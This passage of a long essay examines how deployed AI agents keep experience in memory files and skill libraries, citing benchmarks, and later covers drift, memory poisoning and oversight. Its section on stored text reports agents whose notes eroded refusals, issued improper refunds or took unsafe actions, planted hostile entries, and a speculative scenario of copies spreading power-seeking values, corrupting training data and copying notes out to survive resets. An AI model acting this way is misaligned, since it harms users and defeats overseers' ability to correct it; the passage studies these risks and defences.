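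Even accurate notes may distract an agent from its work. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about Continual-ARC, describes an agent framework called hermes-agent running GPT-6 Luna. The framework loaded saved skills on nearly every return to a familiar rule, but these contained general advice and brought almost no savings. On the 46 returns where the agent got back material about that particular rule, it solved 52% of the puzzles, compared with 81% on the other 129. The agent may have written more about the harder puzzles, which would explain some or all of that difference. At the low effort setting, the agent ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with memory and 15.4 times without it, which is a more direct sign of distraction. It seems to have relied on old advice when it should have been testing ideas.

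In software work, the product may already contain most of the useful experience. theahura (2026) reports in *Agentics* that letting agents search the transcripts of their earlier sessions did not help on programming tasks, provided they had other sources of context. theahura's company had built a product on the opposite assumption, which makes the report more credible, but it is a practitioner's account and not a controlled study. If the bank's copy had written a comment in the code next to the bad module, its successor would find the warning there, and the bank would lose little by wiping the copy's private notes.

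*Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports on research by Romain Froger and colleagues, who found that agents became less reliable when they worked in one persistent session without resets. Training the agents on sequences of tasks made them more reliable. As with Claude Sonnet 4.5's trouble on long programming jobs, resets may be compensating for a weakness that better training can remove.

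Resets can also help an agent learn. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin et al., 2022) showed that reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, can fit their earliest experience too closely and then learn less from what comes later. Periodically replacing some of the network's weights, or in some agents all of them, with new random values improved performance. The agents lost little in a reset because they kept a record of their past experience and quickly retrained on it.

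That kind of reset, which returns weights to random values, restores a network's ability to learn. The result shows that discarding weights can do little harm when the experience that shaped them survives elsewhere, for instance in records of a copy's work. It doesn't show that a copy would do its job better after a reset, because a developer who resets a language model returns it to a trained master.

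### What a thousand copies could learn together

A developer that resets many copies might lose more than the sum of what each one learned. In his 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that a model able to learn on the job could improve very quickly once widely deployed, because its copies could learn every job in the economy at the same time and combine what they learned. He thought this might look like an intelligence explosion even if AI systems never became good at designing their successors.

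If that is right, wiping the bank's copy is a loss to other firms as well as the bank. The location of the bad module is useful only to the bank, but the copy may also have found a good general method for tracing failures in old, undocumented software, which would help every other firm that has such software. The benchmarks so far measure what an agent's experience does for that agent, so they leave out this benefit to other copies.

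The returns from pooling probably diminish as the number of copies grows, because copies in similar jobs learn the same things. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting a certain problem during six months of work, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n copies meets it is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 copies and more than 99.99% for 1,000. More copies would add almost nothing about this problem, but they would help with rarer ones. A problem that each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting has about a 10% chance of turning up among 1,000 copies and a 63% chance among 10,000.

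How fast the returns diminish therefore depends on how much of the value lies in rare problems. For routine insurance claims, a few hundred copies might find nearly everything worth knowing. Fraud investigation or medical diagnosis might keep producing useful surprises for much longer. If the first few hundred copies do find most of what there is to learn, a developer could keep a small number of experienced copies in each trade and reset the rest often.

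Continual-ARC includes a small test of pooled learning. One learner serves two or four users, each working on their own set of rules, and trains on all their puzzles. With two users, according to Lorica, the success rate on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%. Lenton and colleagues found that performance on unseen rules improved with more users, which they attribute to more varied training data.

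This result is encouraging for Patel's argument, but it comes from four users rather than a thousand firms. No two users shared a rule, so each new user brought something the learner had never seen. A thousand copies processing the same kind of insurance claim would encounter much less variety. The experiment also pooled experience in a single set of weights that kept changing as it served everyone. A developer who relies on a tested master would want to avoid this.

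### Whether long contexts are enough

Some researchers expect longer contexts to make weight updates unnecessary. A copy would keep its working history in context and learn from it directly, as the most successful agents in Continual Learning Bench did. Copies could then improve at their jobs without the developer changing the tested weights.

The benchmark supports this only for short histories. Its longest series had 120 problems, and it didn't test any agent that learned by changing its weights. If the bank's copy read and wrote a million tokens every working day, six months of work would come to about 125 million tokens, more than 60 times what Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in. The copy would have to leave out or summarize most of that, and would then depend on the kind of note-taking many agents still do badly. Continual-ARC raises a further doubt, since stored text helped little with unseen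 rules. But its text-based learners carried over notes, programs and examples, so a model that could see its complete history might do better.

If a copy learned entirely this way, its weights would never change, and the developer would have to look for any drift in the transcript. But the developer can cut text, so it could give the hospitals' new negotiator the list of what each supplier had conceded and leave out the conversations in which the old copy won the concessions.

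## Keeping experience outside the weights: memory files and skill libraries

A developer can restore a copy's weights without losing what the copy learned, as long as the weights stay frozen during use and whatever the copy learns goes into an external store of text and code.

With Anthropic's memory tool, the customer holds the memory files and can back them up, edit them or give them to another copy without a training run. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, which announced the tool, reports that on a test of long search tasks, clearing old material out of the context improved performance by 29%, and combining this with the memory tool improved it by 39%. Adding the tool therefore improved performance by about 8% over clearing alone.

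### The memory cycle

A store is useful only if the copy chooses well what to record, writes it down clearly, organizes it, finds it again, uses it properly and corrects it when it proves wrong.

Deciding what to record is hard because the copy doesn't yet know what work is coming. The experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files tested this with the game *Pokémon Red*. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's memory study, reports that the older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, wrote a file for every battle, item and character it met. After about 10,000 steps, it had only one of the game's badges. Its notes went out of date as the game changed, and in one stretch of 17 steps it created six files, deleted nine and didn't move. Claude Fable 5, the newer model with far fewer files, had four badges. It left out anything the screen would show it anyway, such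 as its money and position, and kept plans, routes and rules it had tested. The bank's copy could do the same by recording why a module is dangerous without copying the code into its notes.

Developers can make a model's memory less useful by being too specific about what to record. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only their failures, both lost most of the gain from having a memory.

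Models also differ in what they write. On the database questions described in the previous section, Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to form a hypothesis about a wrong answer, test it and write a rule for future questions, and most of its entries recorded the evidence for the rule. A fresh copy needs that evidence because it doesn't remember the test and can't otherwise tell a finding from a guess.

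Even a rule marked as tested may rest on very little evidence. Fable 5 threw seven balls at a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, and missed every time. It then changed the rhythm of its button presses, caught the Magikarp, and wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three failures. The new rhythm may have helped, but one catch could easily have been luck.

PyTorchKR divides a store into four layers: complete transcripts, notes chosen from them, pages that connect the notes by topic, and a short text that the system loads at the start of every session. The upper layers can stay short if they point to the details below. Claude Code, for example, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which is an index to the rest.

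Copies don't always open their memory files. Sonnet 4.6 read its memory before answering in fewer than half of cases unless someone told it to, while Sonnet 5 did so in about nine out of ten. Loading notes automatically avoids this problem but also puts any false note into every session. Claude Code's documentation warns that models follow long instruction files less closely, which limits how much a developer can load this way.

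A model that finds the right note may still use it badly. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), a report by the AI memory company Engram, describes an experiment in which small open-weight models answered questions using notes written by other models. Engram kept the notes fixed and trained the models with reinforcement learning to use them, which raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. A trained model still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes, so it had probably learned how to use notes in general. A developer could train the master this way before testing it, and every copy would then have the ability after every reset.

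Correction may be the most neglected step. Bronsdon cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing or discarding it. Anthropic's documentation suggests periodically deleting files that haven't been opened for a long time. That is sensible for most notes, but it could delete the bank copy's only note about the year-end accounts a month before the next year-end. For software projects, the documentation recommends a progress log and a checklist in which the agent marks a feature as complete only after testing it, so that the next session doesn't build on a broken feature.

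### One lesson as a log entry, a note and a skill

Suppose the bank's copy changes how the payment software stores interest rates, and that night's run stops because the account totals don't match. Two hours later, the copy discovers that an undocumented module, LEDGER7, also reads the rates file and fails unless every rate has exactly four decimal places. The copy could keep this lesson in three forms.

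| Form | What the copy stores | What a fresh copy gains | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | The error messages, each attempted repair and its result, with times | Evidence of what happened | The fresh copy may search the log only after it has caused the same failure |
| Note | "LEDGER7 needs four decimal places in the rates file. Confirmed in two test runs, 3 March." | It can avoid this failure from its first day | Someone replaces LEDGER7, and the note becomes false |
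| Skill | Steps for changing any file the nightly run uses, and a script that finds every module reading the file, runs the job on yesterday's data and compares the totals | It can catch this failure and similar ones in other modules | The fresh copy may not realize that the skill applies, or the script may stop working |

The log takes longest to read, but it is the best protection against a wrong diagnosis. If the diagnosis was wrong, the note and the skill will both contain the mistake, and a successor can find it only by reading the error messages in the log. The note takes the least effort to use. The skill is the only form worth sending to the other firms, because they don't have LEDGER7 and the skill contains nothing confidential about the bank.

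Storage is cheap, so the bank has little reason not to keep the note, the skill and the log. It can load the note automatically and store the other two where a copy can find them.

### Playbooks that grow by small additions

An agent's notes can deteriorate even if every lesson in them was good when the agent wrote it. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote its whole memory after each task. After 60 tasks, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved with no memory at all.

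Their method, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It stores experience as a playbook of separate entries, each containing one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with counts of how often the entry has helped or misled. One model plays three roles:

1. The generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful and which were misleading.
2. The reflector studies the attempt and works out what went right or wrong.
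3. The curator turns those lessons into a few new or corrected entries.

An ordinary program then merges the entries into the playbook and removes duplicates, so the model never condenses the whole playbook into a summary that loses detail.

Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other applications. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, averaged 42.4% without a playbook and 59.4% with one built from training tasks. When they removed the reflector and let the system go through the training tasks only once, the model averaged 55.1%, keeping about three quarters of the improvement.

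ACE worked nearly as well on AppWorld without the correct answers, reaching 57.2%, because the agent could see whether its code ran. Labelling items in financial documents gave no such signal, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when the agent updated its playbook without the correct answers, but rose to 76.7% with them. The hospitals' copy never finds out a supplier's lowest price, so its situation is closer to labelling without the answers, and its playbook could fill up with confident but untested advice.

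Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed instructions than with short summaries. The Pokémon results seem to suggest the opposite, and ACE was the most expensive system in Continual Learning Bench and captured little of the available gain. This may be partly because AppWorld's applications stay the same between tasks, so a detailed description of them remains accurate, while most details of a Pokémon game soon become outdated. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent improve the procedure it uses to build its context. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many attempts. The right amount of detail probably depends on the task, and developers will have to find it by testing.

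Separate entries are also easier to remove than material trained into the weights. If a client withdraws permission to use its data, or an expert finds a mistake, the developer can delete the relevant entries and keep the rest.

### Voyager and the first skill library

A playbook contains advice, which the model has to turn into action each time. An agent can instead store the action itself, as a program. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that did this in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 and never changed its weights. The agent repeated a loop:

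1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, for example its location, its possessions and what it has already managed to do.
2. The system searches the library for the five skills that best match the task and shows their code to GPT-4.
3. GPT-4 writes a program, the game runs it, and GPT-4 sees any errors or messages, such as that it needs two more planks.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the program achieved the task and suggests improvements if it didn't. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moves on to another task.
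5. If the program passes, the system saves it in the library under a description of what it does. Later programs can use it as a building block.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other agents Wang and colleagues tested. They then removed parts of the system one at a time. Choosing tasks at random reduced the number of items by 93%, and removing the check in step 4 reduced it by 73%. Without the library, the agent made good progress at first and then levelled off. It reached wooden and stone tools about as quickly as the full system, but it needed 29 rounds instead of 21 to reach iron and never made a diamond tool, which the full system did in one run out of three. This is consistent with a library helping mainly by letting the agent build harder skills out of easier ones.

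Another experiment is more relevant to a developer who resets copies. Wang and colleagues took away the agent's possessions, put it in a new world and gave it four tasks it had never done. The model was still the same GPT-4, so only the library carried over. They ran the same test on AutoGPT, a different agent, which failed every task on its own. The table gives the average number of rounds each agent needed and, where some attempts failed, how many of the three succeeded.

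| Task | Voyager with its library | Voyager without it | AutoGPT with Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 | 30 | 30 (1 of 3) |
| Lava bucket | 21 | 27 | Failed |
| Compass | 18 | 26 | 30 (2 of 3) |

With the skill library, Voyager needed 22% to 47% fewer rounds. The reduction appeared in all four tasks, though three attempts per task are too few to measure it precisely. AutoGPT's results suggest that a skill library can be useful even to an agent that didn't write it, which is promising for a developer who wants to share one copy's skills with a thousand others.

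However, the old programs still worked because the new world had the same rules as the old one. A better comparison for the bank's copy would be a move to another bank that runs the same software. The second GPT-4 also sometimes failed to recognize success when checking Voyager's work. For instance, it did not treat spider string as a sign that the agent had killed a spider.

### Skill files that models write for themselves

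In 2025, Anthropic introduced a standard format for skills. A skill is a structured document that describes when to use it, which steps to follow and what background knowledge they require. Some skills also include scripts. Other companies' products, including Cursor, GitHub and OpenAI's Codex, adopted the format, and one catalogue lists more than 200,000 skills. In a test by the software company LangChain, coding agents completed 82% of tasks with skills and 9% without.

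Those results are encouraging for skill files in general, but a developer who wants to keep copies' experience needs the copies to write good skill files. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu et al., 2026) tested how well models do this. It includes 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms, fixing security bugs and analysing financial data, with 100 variations in total. Six Claude and Gemini models each wrote skills after seeing one variation of a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used those skills to try all the variations, so that differences in the results would come mainly from the skills.

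Sonnet 4.6 solved 10.2% of the problems without skills and 74.5% with skills written by people. With skills written by models, it averaged between 27% and 31%, depending on how the models produced them. The best combination of model and method reached 38.8%, which closed about 45% of the gap between no skills and human-written ones.

The comparison somewhat favours people. Zhong and colleagues included a problem only if a model had solved it at least once with the human-written skill and an agent without skills usually failed. Their models are also several releases old, and a copy that had done a job for six months would have far more to draw on than one example. But more examples may help less than one would hope. In a small test on office tasks, accuracy was 57% with skills that Sonnet 4.6 wrote from one example and 23% with skills it wrote from three. The model seems to have written vaguer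 instructions to cover all three examples.

Zhong and colleagues found that the model-written skills covered only about 40% of the important points, compared with 93% for the human-written ones. In open-ended work, using skills could make results worse. On tasks that included tidying up files, accuracy fell from 17% without skills to 4% with skills that models had revised after reviewing their own attempts.

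Repeated self-review didn't fix this. Over four rounds on office tasks, accuracy rose slightly at first and then fell sharply. When the model could question a teacher that had seen the human-written skill, accuracy kept rising. So the bank's copy would probably learn more from a short conversation with one of the bank's engineers than from rereading its own skill file.

Voyager also wrote its own skills, and its library was clearly useful. One likely reason for the difference is that Voyager saved its skills as programs, and only after they had passed a check in the game. In SkillLearnBench, at least 98.9% of the skills each method produced contained only written instructions, while about a third of the human-written skills came with scripts. A developer could require copies to include a script wherever possible and to run it successfully before saving the skill.

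### Dreaming

A copy can't easily judge its own notes in the middle of a job. Anthropic has added a separate process, called dreaming, to review them afterwards. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled review of past sessions and stored memories that looks for patterns and reorganizes the memories. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, it reads an existing store and up to 100 sessions, then builds a new store without the duplicates and outdated entries. It leaves the old store intact, so a developer can compare the two and go back if the new one is worse. Researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley had earlier proposed a similar use of idle time, called sleep-time compute.

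Dreaming can catch mistakes because it checks notes against the transcripts. It corrected the false note mentioned in the previous section, in which Claude had recorded a landmark in the Pokémon game on the wrong side of a mountain. Claude reached the next city only with the corrected note.

Dreaming can also build new material, such as a wiki of linked pages. Anthropic tried this on about 350,000 internal files, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents read files, wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the company and graded the answers against a list of criteria. 机器之心 reports that answers met 53% of the criteria when Claude could only search the files, 48% with only the wiki, and 61% with both. Claude also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question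 when it had both.

The eight-point improvement is uncertain because the experiment used only 25 questions. The experiment also measured how well agents organize documents that people wrote, which may be easier than organizing an agent's own experience. But more dreaming had a large effect. After two sessions, the wiki alone met 13% of the criteria, so the agents were clearly adding useful material over the other 126 sessions.

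Wikis seem to help most when an answer is spread over several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required combining documents, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case, Claude turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki without summarizing anything.

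Copies that share a store can also interfere with one another. In a simulated company acquisition, several agents wrote to the same table of contract terms in a shared wiki and overwrote one another's entries. A legal brief based on that wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Claude then reviewed the failures and changed the instructions so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms exactly. The next brief contained more of the facts. A thousand copies writing to one library would need similar rules about who may change what.

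### What text holds badly

Experienced negotiators often can't explain how they know that a supplier is about to give way. A frozen copy differs somewhat because its weights haven't changed, so a reset can't remove any practised skill from them. The copy may have noticed patterns in its context that it never wrote down, and these disappear at the end of the session unless someone keeps the transcript. The greater loss is probably the skill that training would have given it. Engram's models improved considerably through training even though their notes stayed the same, and in Continual-ARC only training clearly helped with unfamiliar rules.

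Very large bodies of knowledge are also hard to keep as text, because a copy can bring only a little of that text into its context at a time. This matters a great deal when nearly every decision depends on thousands of details, as it might in an unfamiliar language or legal system, and less when a copy needs one fact about one contract. Even with both search and a wiki, Claude missed 39% of the criteria on the Stainless questions.

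A copy must still suspect that there is something to look for. A fresh copy changing the bank's interest rates has no reason to search for LEDGER7, a module it has never heard of. The old copy could have filed the note under the name of the rates file, but only if it had thought about what its successor would be doing. In SkillLearnBench, Sonnet 4.6 left between 16% and 40% of the model-written skills unused, depending on the method.

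A developer can look for such gaps before deleting the old copy. It can start a fresh copy with the same files, give it some jobs the old one has already done, and see which notes it fails to find. The old copy, which still has its context, can then rewrite or refile those notes.

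## Can stored text be checked, and can it carry drift?

Suppose the hospitals' copy writes in its notes, "Tell suppliers that a rival has offered 10% less, even if none has." A reviewer can find and delete that sentence. If training had put the same habit into the copy's weights, nobody could find it by reading them, and undoing the training would also remove whatever else the copy learned from it. This is the main argument for keeping experience as text, which a developer can also search, filter and compare with last week's version.

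### Legible and bounded updates

An update to a copy is legible if people can read what changed, and bounded if it can move the copy only a limited distance from the tested master. Both are matters of degree. Plain-language notes are legible, and they are fairly well bounded while the weights stay frozen, because the model reading them is always the one the developer tested. Months of training on the job usually change a copy in ways people can't read, and can move it arbitrarily far from the master.

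A method can limit how a model changes without letting people read what it learned. Some memory systems sit outside the model but store lists of numbers that people can't read. The method from Liu and colleagues moves weights only within the ranges that rounding allows, so the changes are bounded, but people can't read them either.

Text also lets a developer check what a copy doesn't know. *Route to Remember* (2026) compares memory kept as text with memory trained into weights. Text did better when the right answer was that the information had never been recorded. The models with trained memory invented salaries and body weights, and gave different answers to the same question at different times. A firm that has to prove its copy kept nothing about a former client can search the copy's files, but it has no comparable way to search weights.

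### Drift without new weights

Freezing a copy's weights limits how much stored text can change its behavior, but perhaps less than one would hope. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its experience. Its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, never changed. When they then asked it for harmful code, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context. The share of requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

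The strategies came from fixing bugs, so a reviewer looking for dangerous advice might have approved all of them. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. That recovered a little over a quarter of the loss, while wiping the files would have recovered all of it.

Drift through memory can also be sudden. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely until about round 60, then started giving refunds it shouldn't have. A few rounds earlier, it had refunded an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Each check used only ten test questions, so the change may look sharper than it was. But a developer who inspected the files at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. When the researchers trained models on data the models had generated, safety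 declined gradually.

Everyday requests can loosen a copy's rules even if nobody rewards a mistake. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated 24-turn conversations with OpenClaw, a personal assistant that keeps files about its user and its own working habits. The assistant tended to turn one-off requests into permanent rules. If an engineer at the bank once tells the copy to skip the usual confirmation late on a Friday, the copy might record that this engineer doesn't want confirmations.

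Xu and colleagues scored how far the changed files weakened the need for permission, widened the use of tools and encouraged unsupervised action. Across four models, scores ranged from 3.9 to 6.7 after ordinary conversations and from 3.7 to 7.1 after conversations with one planted malicious instruction, so the attack added little. The scores measure what the files contain, not how often an agent would have acted on it.

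Even skills that contain only good advice can make an agent less safe. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, gave harmless skills to agents running on five fairly small models. Success on ordinary tasks rose by an average of 10.3 percentage points, but on harmful requests, the share of attempts that included an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points. In one case, a simulated household agent refused to microwave a phone. After it was given general instructions for household tasks, it microwaved the phone even though it recognized the danger.

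Part of the increase probably comes from greater competence, since an agent that can do more things can also do more harmful things. But the phone example shows a change in what the agent was willing to do. Skills written by experts had a similar effect, so the problem isn't limited to skills that agents write for themselves. Improving the skills with feedback from ordinary tasks raised performance by a further 9.6 points and unsafe actions by 4.9.

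In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of files that an agent can change. They gave personal-assistant agents ordinary tasks that encouraged them to become faster or more thorough, then tested whether the agents still protected private information and asked for permission. Agents that had changed their files failed 43.9% of 720 safety tests, while unchanged agents failed none. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that only the changed agent would fail. Across all the versions of the tasks they tried, changed agents failed 32% of the time and unchanged agents 24%.

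They also built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and is meant to stop harmful responses. They tested it on one of their three models.

| What the agent could change | Safety tests failed, all models | Harmful responses the monitor stopped, one model |
|---|---|---|
| How it handles memory | 37.1% | 88.9% |
| Its standing instructions | 38.8% | 90.0% |
| Its tools and skills | 55.8% | 54.8% |

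Tools and skills did worst on both measures. One agent wrote a tool that left private details in a document unless asked to remove them. An agent using that tool can reason sensibly and still leak the details, because the fault is in the code. Saving skills as tested programs worked well for Voyager, but the tests need to cover privacy and permissions as well as whether the program works.

### Planted entries

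Someone may also put false or hostile entries into a memory on purpose. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) cites OWASP, a software-security organization, which calls this memory poisoning and defines it as lasting corruption of an agent's memory that affects its later decisions. An attacker might write to a shared store directly, or leave text on a web page that the agent reads and saves. The hardest case to detect is an agent that behaves well for a long time and starts adding bad entries once others trust it.

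In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a setup very close to that of a developer who resets copies but keeps their files. After every task, they deleted everything except the skill library, including the conversation. Each series of tasks had nine with harmful instructions, nine related harmless ones, and three final harmless ones in a new session. They tried 21 combinations of agents and methods for writing skills, all on the same model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the final tasks, after the harmful instructions had been deleted.

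On average, agents caused harm in 13.1% of the final tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, this fell to 1.5%, so agents could write skills fairly safely as long as nobody supplied bad material. But in two combinations they studied more closely, just three harmful tasks raised the rate from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

Safety training helps against some of these attacks. *MEMSAD* (2026) reports tests of three known methods for planting entries in a memory of 1,000 entries. The most effective method succeeded 90% of the time against an old model without safety training and 20% of the time against a safety-trained one. The other two never succeeded against the safety-trained model. Even a 20% success rate is serious if a thousand copies read the same store.

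### Values that spread themselves

Alex Mallen, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on the spread of misaligned values, is more worried about copies that plant entries themselves. Most copies that share a long-term memory want only to do their current task well, so they have no reason to care what later copies value. Occasionally, one forms a goal that outlasts its task, perhaps because the task was very ambitious, and writes a note to persuade later copies to share it. Those it persuades write more notes, so values that lead a copy to seek influence over later copies can become common even if they were rare at first. Many such values are dangerous because gaining power would help a copy act on them.

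Mallen's example is an AI that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It sometimes leaves notes that make later copies care more about the issue. Eventually they care enough to try to take power from the developer, for instance by secretly corrupting the training data for future models.

Mallen calls this risk speculative, and there is no clear example of it yet. One objection is that frozen weights make it unlikely, because even a deliberate search might not find a text that turns a well-trained model into a schemer. Notes that recommend shortcuts are easy to come up with and help immediately, so a shared memory would accumulate sloppy habits long before it accumulated schemes. Mallen responds that long-term goals are more natural in deployment than in training, because a copy's work still matters after its session ends.

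The objection seems fairly strong for plain text. It also fits the experiments so far, in which agents picked up shortcuts and looser rules, though the researchers weren't looking for attempts to influence later copies. It is weaker for memories that people can't read, because a developer would have more trouble noticing such an attempt in them.

One clear disadvantage of text is that it is easier to copy than weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight, and a developer can guard it closely. The notes and skills that distinguish one copy from another may take up less than a megabyte. A drifted copy could send these files to another account that uses the same model, and a reset would delete only the original files. If the drift were in the weights, the copy would have to smuggle out at least an adapter and find somewhere to run it.

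### How far inspection scales

Suppose each of the thousand copies writes ten entries a day. A reviewer who spends one minute on each can read 480 in an eight-hour day, so the developer would need 21 reviewers. A large company could afford that, and it could save money by reading only the entries that more than one copy will use.

Reading entries one at a time may not be enough, because harmless entries can be harmful together. A memory with 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs, and checking each pair for one minute would take a reviewer about four years of full-time work. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) built memories with this problem in *MemEvoBench*. Each misleading entry was mostly accurate but left out a warning or generalized too far. For example, several entries reporting that coffee relieved someone's headache might lead the agent to recommend far too much coffee.

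Xie and colleagues tested nine models, all now rather old, with simulated users who rewarded risky shortcuts and punished caution. Unsafe responses rose from 71.6% to 87.8% over three rounds. When models gave advice, much of the danger came from the memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 67% of the first-round questions with memory and 27% without it. On tool-use tasks, however, the two models also tested without memory were about as unsafe either way.

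Removing most of the bad entries may not help much. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made 38% to 83% of tool calls worse, depending on the model, while neutral memories made 5% to 12% worse. A small share of biased entries did almost as much damage as a memory full of them.

The developer will probably want AI systems to do most of the checking. When Xie and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for correcting its memory and let it search the web, its rate of unsafe answers in the first round fell from 67% to 19%. But most models became worse at identifying misleading entries in later rounds. Simple automatic rules can fail completely. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector that flagged every session in which an agent recalled something and then sent a message. It couldn't distinguish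 an agent stealing data from an honest one that looked up a deadline and emailed its team, because they differed only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignored.

Mao and colleagues had more success by checking each skill twice, once when the agent wrote it and again when a later task used it. In tests on OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The agent also completed fewer of the final tasks, 40.7% instead of 53.3%, because the repairs sometimes removed steps it needed. A gentler version, which tested each repaired skill on harmless tasks before accepting it, brought completion back to 52.0%, close to the rate without checking, with 5.3% harm.

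Mallen's argument also suggests that a copy that finds a note persuasive may not report it. Notes could instead be checked by a fresh copy of the master that keeps no memory between checks. The developer could also track how often copies refer to each note and have people read the ones that spread unusually fast.

Reviewers can also approve a note that misrepresents what the copy learned. The hospitals' copy might get lower prices by inventing rival offers but record only that suppliers respond well to competition. The note would not mention the dishonesty, but a successor trying to follow it might start inventing offers too.

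Notes can become misleading without any dishonesty. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarizing moves a memory away from the truth. A rule marked "confirmed in two test runs, 3 March" might later be marked only "confirmed" and then lose the label entirely, so that it looks certain. Summarizing may also remove the conditions that made an action safe. Zhang, Shen and colleagues found that skills led to more unsafe actions than the full records of the work they came from. A reviewer therefore needs access to the original transcripts, at least for notes that many copies will use.

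Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works in *Always-On Agents*, which Bronsdon cites. They counted 269 that deal with retrieving stored information and 200 that deal with writing it, but only 88 on auditing, 66 on forgetting and 27 on rollback, which means undoing a change and its effects. They searched especially hard for work on these neglected topics, so the true imbalance may be larger. None of the works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what it costs.

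### Rollback in practice

Commercial products already offer some of the necessary tools. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records every change and the agent and session that made it. Developers can return to an earlier version or remove sensitive text from the history. According to the online publication i-SCOOP, the service keeps old versions for 30 days and the most recent ones for longer. The service has no restore command, so developers have to fetch the old text and write it back.

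Thirty days may be too short for drift that takes six months to notice. If the bank discovers in September that a note from March was wrong, the version from before the mistake may be gone. The bank can avoid this by exporting versions and storing them itself, which costs little because the notes are text.

Deleting the bad note may also leave copies of the mistake elsewhere. Ding and colleagues point out that a deletion has to reach every summary, index and skill an agent derived from the original. If dreaming has merged the bank's note into a wiki page, for example, the page will still contain the error. Each derived entry should list its sources, so the developer can find everything derived from a bad one.

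Catching a bad change early avoids much of this work. Xu and colleagues built StateGuard, which compares an agent's files before and after each conversation, has other models judge the changes, and restores the old text where a change looks risky. It reduced the study's harm score to almost zero for all four models. But it also rejected many harmless changes, so a copy using it would learn less.

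A developer can also limit what copies may write. Anthropic's service lets a firm give its agents a shared read-only store and separate writable stores for individual users. The bank could keep facts, such as LEDGER7's need for four decimal places, in a writable store and instructions, such as when to ask for approval, in a read-only one. The copy could propose a new instruction, and an engineer would decide whether to add it.

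This separation is useful but incomplete, because a copy can treat a fact as an instruction. "The head engineer always approves these changes" describes a person, but a copy might take it as permission to stop asking. Xu and colleagues found that routine conversations did most of their damage in memory files. Ding and colleagues suggest labelling each entry as evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment, and recording who authorized it and where it applies. The software around the model could then require approval for a change to the payment system, even if the copy's notes include that sentence about the head engineer.

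Restoring a file, like a reset, does not undo what the copy has already done. Ding and colleagues distinguish between restoring a memory, unwinding a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Outside effects are the hardest to reverse, and some can't be reversed at all. A developer can at least record which notes the copy used for each action. If the bank's copy relied on the bad note for twelve changes to the payment software, the bank's engineers can check those twelve changes instead of six months of work.

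## Training the master on what a copy learned

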